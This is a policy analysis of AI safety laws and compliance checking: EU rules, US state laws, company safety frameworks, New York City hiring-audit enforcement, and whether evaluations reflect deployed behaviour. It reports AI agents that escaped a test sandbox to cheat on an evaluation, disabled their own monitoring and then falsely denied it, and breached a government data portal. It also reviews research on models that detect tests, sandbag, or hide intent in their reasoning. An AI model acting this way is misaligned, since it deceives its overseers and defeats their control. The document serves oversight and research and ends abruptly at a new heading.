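Classification starts from the purpose the provider specifies, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* explains that, under draft guidelines, a provider couldn't rely on disclaimers or a narrow description if people are realistically going to use the system for high-risk purposes. The guidelines would therefore take expected use into account, but they wouldn't require anyone to measure actual use. The 2026 amendment reduced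 the information that these providers have to register, but national authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

Exempting a system benefits the provider greatly because it removes nearly all the high-risk duties for that system, but it doesn't reduce the provider's duties for its other systems.

A company can also earn relief by launching early. High-risk systems already on the EU market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the European Union's amendment, selling a single unit before the deadline extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to launch systems for sensitive uses that may never have to meet the rules. Frequent redesigns would limit this benefit, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

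Some laws also exempt developers below a threshold of revenue or training compute, and the company usually supplies the figures.

### A safeguard that has to work

The EU's newest prohibition relies much less on trust. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers products designed for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if people could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it, unless the generator has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

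The safeguards have to prevent that output reliably, so a filter that doesn't work would not protect the provider. The provider also has to correct misuse that it sees or hears about. According to the amendment's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users make foreseeable attempts to get around them.

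This rule counts a capability only with evidence of how it performs. It is too new for anyone to know how strictly regulators will read "reliably." The harm it covers is also relatively easy to test for, since an inspector can send the product a few hundred requests and look at the results. A regulator can't check protection against a catastrophic cyberattack so directly.

### Access before release

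The US government's arrangement is the hardest to classify. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials could then run tests themselves instead of relying on the developer's account.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so officially a developer gains nothing by taking part. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. If that is right, a developer that cooperates gains permission to sell its product, which is worth far more than any other credit described here.

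In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not disclose details of the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a good test result excuses a company from anything else.

### The answers side by side

The table gives each rule's status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it counts | Who attests | What the firm gains | Can it offset another duty? |
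|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use | Document, test | Developer, subject to Commission review | An accepted way to show compliance | No |
| EU harmonized standards for high-risk AI | Duties start December 2027 or August 2028 | Document, capability, test | Provider, sometimes an outside body | Presumption of conformity | Sometimes replaces an outside assessment |
| EU self-classification (Article 6) | Starts December 2027 | Document stating intended use | Provider | Exemption from most high-risk duties | Removes duties for that system only |
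| EU ban on sexual deepfakes | In force since December 2, 2026 | Capability and evidence that it works | Provider, subject to regulators | Freedom to sell the product | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | Document, use | Developer | No fine | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Document | Developer | No fine | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | Document, use | Developer, then an auditor as well | No fine | Only by meeting an equivalent federal rule |
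| Texas safe harbor | In force | Document, use | Company, subject to the courts | Protection from liability | Yes, it excuses a violation |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts January 2027 unless a court delays it | Document, human review | Company | No fine | No |
| US pre-release access | Voluntary, terms unpublished | Test | Government | Officially nothing | Unknown |

The classifications involve some judgment. SB 53 and the Illinois act count as "use" because a company can be fined for ignoring its framework, even if the violation might go unnoticed. No rule in the table gives a company credit for an outcome, such as a low rate of serious incidents, though the deepfake ban comes closest.

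### Why a duty does less harm than an offsetting credit

Most of these rules only impose a duty. AI law has no fleet average, so a developer can't write an unusually careful framework for one model and then use the surplus to release another with weaker protections, or sell the surplus to a competitor. If the developer's staff ignore the framework, the public gains little, but no other limit is loosened, whereas the flex-fuel credit loosened the limit on the rest of the fleet.

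This is the biggest difference between the two cases, and it favors the AI laws. It also means self-classification in the EU, which lets a provider drop other duties, deserves more attention than SB 53, although SB 53 deals with much larger risks.

Legislators can also make the trade themselves before a law passes. SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that SB 1047 would have required outside safety determinations and a way to shut models down, and that SB 53 requires disclosure instead. They also write that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, but that is wrong if Stelling and colleagues are right about the $1 million fines.

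If California would otherwise have adopted the stricter rules, it gave up verification in exchange for documents. But the governor had already rejected those rules, so the alternative may have been no law. The effect of the flex-fuel credit was also hard to judge because it depended on what would have happened without the credit.

### Disclosure as a first step

A defender could argue that these laws mostly count documents by design, because nobody yet knows how to measure an AI model's safety well. On this view, a sensible legislature would first find out what companies are doing and set performance requirements later.

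Guha, Lawrence and colleagues made a version of this argument in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, before any of the three state laws on the largest models existed. They warn that heavy regulation can fail because the necessary technology doesn't exist or because no agency can enforce the rules. They found that no US agency was well placed to audit AI systems, and that it is notoriously hard to ensure that private auditors are independent and accurate. A rule that ignores these limits could be merely cosmetic or make matters worse. They recommend that governments start by collecting information they lack, such as reports of harmful incidents, and work out how to oversee outside auditors.

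Some legislators have described their aims in similar terms. According to the findings in another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the goal is greater transparency, though smaller developers may need additional legislation in the future.

Illinois's experience supports the argument. Advocates failed to get audits into the California and New York laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but Illinois, the third state to act, included them. The 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from transparency to verification. Illinois officials must also report every year from 2029 and recommend any changes the act needs.

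The argument is a good defense of disclosure duties, but it doesn't justify relief. If nobody can tell whether a safeguard works, a legislature has good reason to make companies describe it and equally good reason not to excuse them from anything for doing so. EPA's original rule for E85 followed this logic by setting the credit at zero until someone produced evidence of use.

Disclosure also doesn't always lead to stricter rules. Colorado replaced a duty of care and impact assessments with disclosure before it had tried either. Seth and Sankarapu suggest that one reason weak evidence might persist is that once a law accepts evidence that is quick and cheap to produce, later laws are likely to copy it. They reviewed 21 laws, proposals and voluntary agreements, but they present this as an expectation, not a proven cause. Illinois is a partial exception because it copied the earlier state laws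 but added the audit.

NHTSA defended the flex-fuel credit in 2004 by arguing that it had begun to work and needed more time. Anyone could have repeated that argument every four years. A first step is more convincing when the law already contains the next one. In Illinois, the audits begin in 2028 unless legislators vote to stop them. The EU's code of practice is meant to last only until a harmonized standard replaces it, but that standard has no deadline, and late standards have already delayed the EU's high-risk duties by at least a year.

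## How to check a published safety framework or audit

Until Illinois's audits begin in 2028, outsiders have to judge a company's safety framework from public documents. They need to check whether the company has published a framework, whether it is specific enough that the company could violate it, and whether the company follows it.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve had done so and that six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not.

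### Promises a company can break

Google DeepMind's framework relies heavily on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary," according to Stelling and colleagues. The company complies with this wording whether or not it updates anything, so nobody could show a violation.

OpenAI made a commitment that is much easier to check in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that the company promised to assess each new model and give it a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A reader can check this by looking for the four tiers in the system card, the safety report that comes with a new model.

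OpenAI's promise is checkable but not necessarily demanding, since OpenAI would keep it even if it gave every model the lowest tier for every danger. Meta's framework describes the danger more concretely. In one of its scenarios, an AI system breaks into a company's network without human help, even though the network has up-to-date software and the best standard protections. Testers could build such a network and see whether a model gets in.

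SB 53 gives companies a reason to prefer vague wording, because it lets them choose their promises and then penalizes them for breaking those promises. Before SB 53 became law, Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework that named specific levels of capability that would count as dangerous, but the final version, released in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, scored above the draft's levels on cybersecurity tests. xAI may have removed the levels for reasons other than Grok 4's scores, but their removal meant that Grok 4 exceeded no limit in the final framework.

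There is a case for flexible wording, because nobody knows exactly what the next model will be able to do, and a company that commits to one safeguard may later find a better one. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording can be pragmatic. But it leaves outsiders unable to judge the safeguard until the danger has arrived.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

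One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. A framework got 0 percent if it didn't mention this, 25 percent if it covered it with little detail, and 100 percent if its coverage was exemplary. Frameworks with tentative wording such as "we may" scored lower than those with commitments such as "we will."

| Company | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
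|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
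| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score was 18 percent, measured against a deliberately high standard that older industries took decades to reach. It is fairer to compare AI companies with what the industry already does. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

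All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. This is a serious gap, because no test result can exceed a limit the company hasn't set. Seven scored zero on internal audit, so their frameworks gave outsiders no reason to think anyone at the company checks whether staff follow them.

These scores measure documents, so a company with a detailed framework that everyone ignores would do well, and a company with careful staff would do badly if its framework were short. The method also gives credit for having a danger threshold even if the company sets it too high to be useful.

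Rankings also depend on what evidence the raters consider. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which considers broader evidence of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that the researchers scored.

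### Alleged breaches and the companies' replies

Checking whether a company kept its word starts with working out what it promised. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including promises to make sure products are safe before release and to protect their systems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that the first seven signatories limited their commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier." A company whose new model only matched its rivals' could therefore say its commitments did not cover that model.

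xAI's framework provided a simpler case. The company committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

Two more disputes concern OpenAI, and both began with the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In February 2026 it argued that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, that rating called for safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

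According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous." OpenAI said it had used the safety report released with the model to try to clarify what the wording meant. This defense is weak even if OpenAI's reading is right, because a company that can settle the meaning of an unclear promise on the day it releases a model isn't much constrained by that promise.

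The second dispute, in September, was about the four risk tiers. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Nolan and Forlini found no tiers in any of the three system cards. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said of companies' frameworks that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," but they then have to follow through.

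OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had published an assessment and put Astra in its highest category, "critical," so readers got the warning under a different label.

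The answer is much less convincing for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment of that danger, so readers got no equivalent rating. Yet Stelling and colleagues had praised OpenAI for dividing the risks of autonomous AI into unusually detailed categories. A framework can score highly for describing a danger even if the company later publishes no rating for it.

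### What California has done so far

SB 53 also prohibits companies from making misleading statements about their compliance. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted against OpenAI, but his action does not count as a first penalty under that ban.

In August 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued the company on November 15. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

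California also has general consumer protection laws, so an accusation of misleading the public need not be based on SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. If so, OpenAI could have fully complied with the law and the hack could still have happened.

OpenAI later asked California for a stricter law that would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could get past another organization's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

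### OpenAI's incidents and its pause

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. In August OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it could add stronger security controls.

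By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

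On October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes the company as saying this could be "benign" over-persistence, though OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. Even if staff set up the monitoring that a framework describes, an agent can then weaken it without anyone deciding to break the rules.

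There is also evidence that OpenAI acts on its safety concerns even when doing so interrupts its work. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

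The pause went further than most frameworks promise. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to use phrases like "may consider" for steps as drastic as stopping development, so someone relying only on the documents would have had little reason to expect it. But a research model had got online about a month after OpenAI paused work on Astra to improve security, which suggests the earlier fixes were incomplete.

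Nearly all of this record comes from OpenAI, so outsiders can't confirm that 19 is the full number of cases, or that all the relevant training stopped for those eleven days. The count is also a poor way to compare companies, because one that looks hard for incidents and publishes them will seem worse than one that does neither.

### Hiring software in New York City

Laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured compliance across many companies. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, has been in force since July 2023. It is one of the few AI rules for which researchers have measured a gap between what the law requires and what they can find.

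Employers that use a covered tool must hire an independent auditor each year to test it for racial and sex bias. They must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool. Violations can cost $500 to $1,500 a day.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 300 men apply and the tool advances 90 of them, or 30 percent. If it advances 48 of 200 women, or 24 percent, the women's *impact ratio* is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by posting the result.

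*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell students looked for these documents in the fall of 2023. They searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates for 13 (about 3 percent). Only 11 employers had posted both.

The search can't show that about 95 percent of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on what their recruiters do with the scores. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

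Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. Other employers might have sent notices only to people who applied, and the students didn't apply. Some might have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it, and the emails did turn up two more audits. The researchers call this "null compliance," meaning outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a violation.

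Compliance with New York's law is harder to check than E85 use under the flex-fuel credit. The government knew roughly how many flexible-fuel vehicles were on the road, so it could divide E85 sales by that number to estimate average use per vehicle. Nobody knows how many New York employers use a covered tool, so a compliance rate can't be calculated from the 18 audits.

The published results also looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

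Those clients had a motive not to post their audits, since a bad result could help someone sue them for discrimination. At $1,500 a day, the fines for not posting come to at most $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more. The researchers couldn't prove that employers were hiding bad audits, but they found one employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas.

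*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer search, which found 116 audits published by early November 2024, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. But many lacked data on some applicants' race or sex. Tools that appeared to pass the 0.8 test could often have failed it, depending on how those applicants had fared. Some employers and auditors also replaced each old audit with the new one, which erased the record of earlier results.

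### When the state checked the city's checking

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Some of these may not be actual violations. Still, the department's count of one is hard to trust, because it worked without its own formal workbook for such reviews and did not consult the city's technology office.

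The department relied mainly on complaints, but complaints rarely reached it. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, operators misdirected 75 percent of them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. A low number of complaints is therefore not evidence that employers were complying.

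*Null Compliance* blamed the law, saying it gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. The department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations.

It agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also wouldn't commit to fully investigating the potential violations the comptroller had found.

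The department has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. The extra money and staff should help with the lack of resources, but as long as employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, the department will have no complete list of tools to check.

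## How to check an evaluation against the deployed system

Even if a company follows its safety framework, runs an evaluation properly and reports the result honestly, the result can be a poor guide to the product people use. Car regulators have run into three versions of this problem.

The flex-fuel credit is a case of *unused capability*. Laboratory tests correctly measured how the vehicles performed on E85, but the owners filled them with gasoline.

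Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of *test detection*. In September 2015 EPA accused the company of installing software that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, since the wheel barely moves when a car runs on rollers. The cars used their pollution controls in full only during a test, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

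In *poor transfer*, the test is run honestly and the product doesn't behave differently when tested, but ordinary conditions differ from those in the test. For example, drivers accelerate harder than the test requires, or live somewhere colder. Plug-in hybrids had both this problem and unused capability, since owners also charged them less than the rules assumed.

### Telling the failures apart

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions for test results that did not transfer to the road, when the cars were in fact detecting the test. It admitted this only after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

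The road measurements alone could not disprove the excuse, because emissions would be higher on the road under either explanation. To tell which is right, an investigator has to keep the driving the same and change only the signs that the car is being tested, for example by turning the steering wheel while the car is on the rollers. If emissions then jump, the car is detecting the test, whereas a rise only on hills or in cold weather means that the test results transfer poorly to those conditions.

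| Failure | Is the test result true? | What evidence reveals it | AI evaluations most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused capability | Yes | Records of use after release | Tests of optional safeguards |
| Test detection | Only during tests | The same task with and without signs of a test | Tests of honesty, obedience and willingness to help with crimes |
| Poor transfer | Yes, under the test's conditions | Results from ordinary users, tools and languages | Refusal rates and other scores from a fixed set of prompts |

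Tests of how an AI model tends to behave are the most vulnerable to a model that can tell it is being tested, because it can pass by behaving well only during the test. Tests of skill are somewhat safer because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, though it can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

### How European fuel ratings drifted from the road

A carmaker can game a test without software that detects it if engineers can prepare the car beforehand. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, measured how far European fuel ratings diverged from real fuel use once regulators started to rely on the ratings.

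Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on these ratings. The EU then announced a carbon dioxide standard based on them, and several countries tied their car taxes to emissions. No carmaker met the standard at the time. If they had all left their fleets unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

Outside laboratories ran the tests, but carmakers paid them, and the rules were loose. Companies removed side mirrors and roof racks, taped over the seams in the bodywork and overinflated the tires. They could also tune an engine to the exact series of speeds in the test.

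Reynaert and Sallee used records from a Dutch fuel card company. Whenever drivers filled up, the card recorded how much fuel they bought and they typed in their mileage. After removing unreliable entries, the economists had 24 million transactions by 266,000 drivers. They defined the gap as

gap = (fuel use on the road − official fuel use) ÷ official fuel use

A car rated at 4 liters per 100 kilometers that actually burns 6 has a gap of 50 percent between official and real consumption. The average gap was between 12 and 20 percent for cars released from 1998 to 2006, and almost 55 percent for those released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 liters to under 4 between 2006 and 2014, while cars on the road still burned 5.9. About 65 percent of the apparent improvement since the policies began was false.

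The gap grew for every major carmaker, even after the economists controlled for the model of car, the season and the distance driven. The estimated increase by 2014 was 41 percentage points, or 34 after allowing for the car's age. Most of the drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may not be typical. But that would explain the growing gap only if their habits had changed over time relative to other drivers'.

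The study's main weakness is that it infers gaming from the size and timing of the gap. It can't separate the effect of taped seams from the effect of technology that does save fuel, but saves more in the laboratory than on the road. Some of the 65 percent may therefore come from such technology rather than gaming.

Reynaert and Sallee also found that car buyers can gain from gaming, even when it fools them. Overinflating the tires for a test costs less than designing a better engine, and some of the saving reaches buyers as lower prices. Buyers also lose, because they choose cars using false fuel figures. In simulations of the European market, the gain from lower prices was about ten times the loss from bad choices over a wide range of assumptions. Without a standard to meet, gaming would only have hurt buyers, because carmakers could have charged more for fuel savings that didn't exist.

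The simulations leave out the damage to everyone else. The economists valued the missing emissions cuts at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014.

If AI is similar, regulators won't be able to rely on customers to report weak safety tests. A business whose AI supplier spends little on passing its tests may get a better model sooner, at a lower price and with fewer refused requests, while other people bear most of the risk. A lack of customer complaints would therefore be weak evidence that the tests were sound.

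### Models that recognize tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the test, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. This ability is known as *evaluation awareness*. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

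*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it are different things. Evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

The evidence for recognition is the strongest. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from. One possible question was whether the person making the request already seemed to know what a good answer would look like.

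They then calculated how likely a model was to rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors. All three companies have released stronger models since, so the best scores today are probably higher.

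The identity of the model in the transcript biased the ratings. It explained about 11 percent of their variation, and all the models rated real sessions with one Claude model as the most lifelike. A model that answers correctly when asked whether it is looking at a test might not consider the possibility unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, assuming the models answered honestly.

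### Do models act on it?

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) compares 150 pairs of harmful tasks. One task in a pair might ask for a fake transcript from Stanford University, and the other for one from "Test University." The researchers counted a model as complying if it used the document-making tool they provided.

All three models complied more often when the institution was fictional. QwQ, for example, complied 69.7 percent of the time when the institution was fictional and 36.2 percent when it was real. The difference alone is weak evidence that the models detected a test, because a fake transcript from a university that doesn't exist harms nobody.

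So the researchers also edited each model's weights to weaken or strengthen the internal activity that accompanied reasoning about tests. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to find this activity. The table shows how often each model complied with the harmful tasks that named real institutions.

| Model | Unedited | Test awareness weakened | Test awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
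| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Weakening test awareness doubled Qwen3's compliance, which suggests that an ordinary test would make it look safer than it is. It lowered compliance in the other two models, so a test might make them look more dangerous than they are. A regulator therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score.

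However, the edits may have affected more than test awareness, since Qwen3 complied more often after either edit. Abdelnabi and Salem also found no significant change on two other sets of harmful prompts, where another AI model judged the answers.

In a later experiment, reported in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) compared Qwen3's behavior with the reasoning it wrote before answering. They picked 55 harmful prompts that often led the model to mention tests, and ran each one 500 times. Qwen3 refused 34.7 percent of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6 percent when the reasoning described a test of the model's abilities, and 79.8 percent when it described a test of its safety.

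Some of that difference may come from the prompts, because a blatantly dangerous request could make the model both refuse and mention testing. Giving each prompt equal weight narrows the gap between cases where the model doesn't mention testing and cases where it mentions a safety test from 45 to 35 points. The researchers also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning to see whether this changed its answers, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect, so the cause is still uncertain.

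*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes similar evidence from an experiment on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model's statement that it was in a test had little effect on what it did. Such statements are also rare in many settings. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models made them less than 5 percent of the time under every condition.

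### What models leave unsaid

A low rate of statements that mention being tested is only slightly reassuring. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal activity that distinguished tests from real conversations in all six models they examined. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognized a test, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test.

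A model can also keep behaving differently in tests after its reasoning no longer mentions testing. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, which are harmless labels in Python code, more often in situations that looked like tests. They then removed every mention of testing they could detect from the models' reasoning. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65.3 points more often. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to do this, the experiment shows that the behavior is possible but not how common it is.

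Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. Abdelnabi and Salem cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that training that targets a model's written reasoning may not prevent misbehavior and may lead the model to hide its intent.

A developer could cause this by accident. It might penalize a model for taking shortcuts that earn credit for a task without doing it properly, and also penalize written reasoning that mentions these shortcuts. The model could then learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them, and anyone who monitored only the reasoning would think it had improved.

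The European fuel ratings went wrong in much the same way, since pressure to improve the ratings raised them more than it improved actual fuel economy. Carmakers knew they were taping over seams, but an AI developer could publish a misleading figure in good faith. To guard against this, the developer can compare a model's reasoning with a separate record of the model's actions, such as the files it changed.

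When a model often mentions being tested, that is at least a useful warning. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. A rule that gives credit for completing an evaluation should allow for evaluations that end without a verdict, or it will pressure evaluators to give one anyway.

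### What a clean result can't establish

Suppose one model has no hidden objective, and another has one but behaves well whenever it detects a test. Both will produce the same test results, so a regulator who sees only those results can't tell the models apart.

Seth and Sankarapu made this argument in May 2026. They hold that tests of behavior can't verify the absence of hidden objectives, however well the testers do their job, and that AI laws increasingly ask for this kind of assurance. They divide claims about a model as follows:

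| Claim | Are tests of behavior enough? | Is evidence from inside the model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Its bias or robustness is within set limits | Yes | No |
| It has a particular capability | Yes | No |
| It has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| It does not deceive | No | Yes |

Seth and Sankarapu concede that ordinary testing is often adequate for narrow properties with moderate stakes, and that it is the best evidence available for many claims.

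The table may slightly overrate ordinary tests. A model that recognizes a bias test could pass it by behaving differently, although auditors can avoid this by examining real decisions, such as an employer's past hiring. Capability tests are also more conclusive when a model succeeds than when it fails. A model that breaks into a practice network is clearly able to do so, but one that fails may lack the skill, the right tools or a reason to try.

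One objection is that aviation and medicine rely on test results without demanding certainty. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers and doctors understand better how their products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions those products will face.

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model. Testers would use probes to look for signs of deception, disable parts of the model to see whether its behavior changes, and compare it before and after safety training. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones.

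But independent testers rarely have the access this requires, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own. They say they would substantially revise their position if, over the next two or three years, ordinary tests routinely detected hidden objectives before release.

### The version people use

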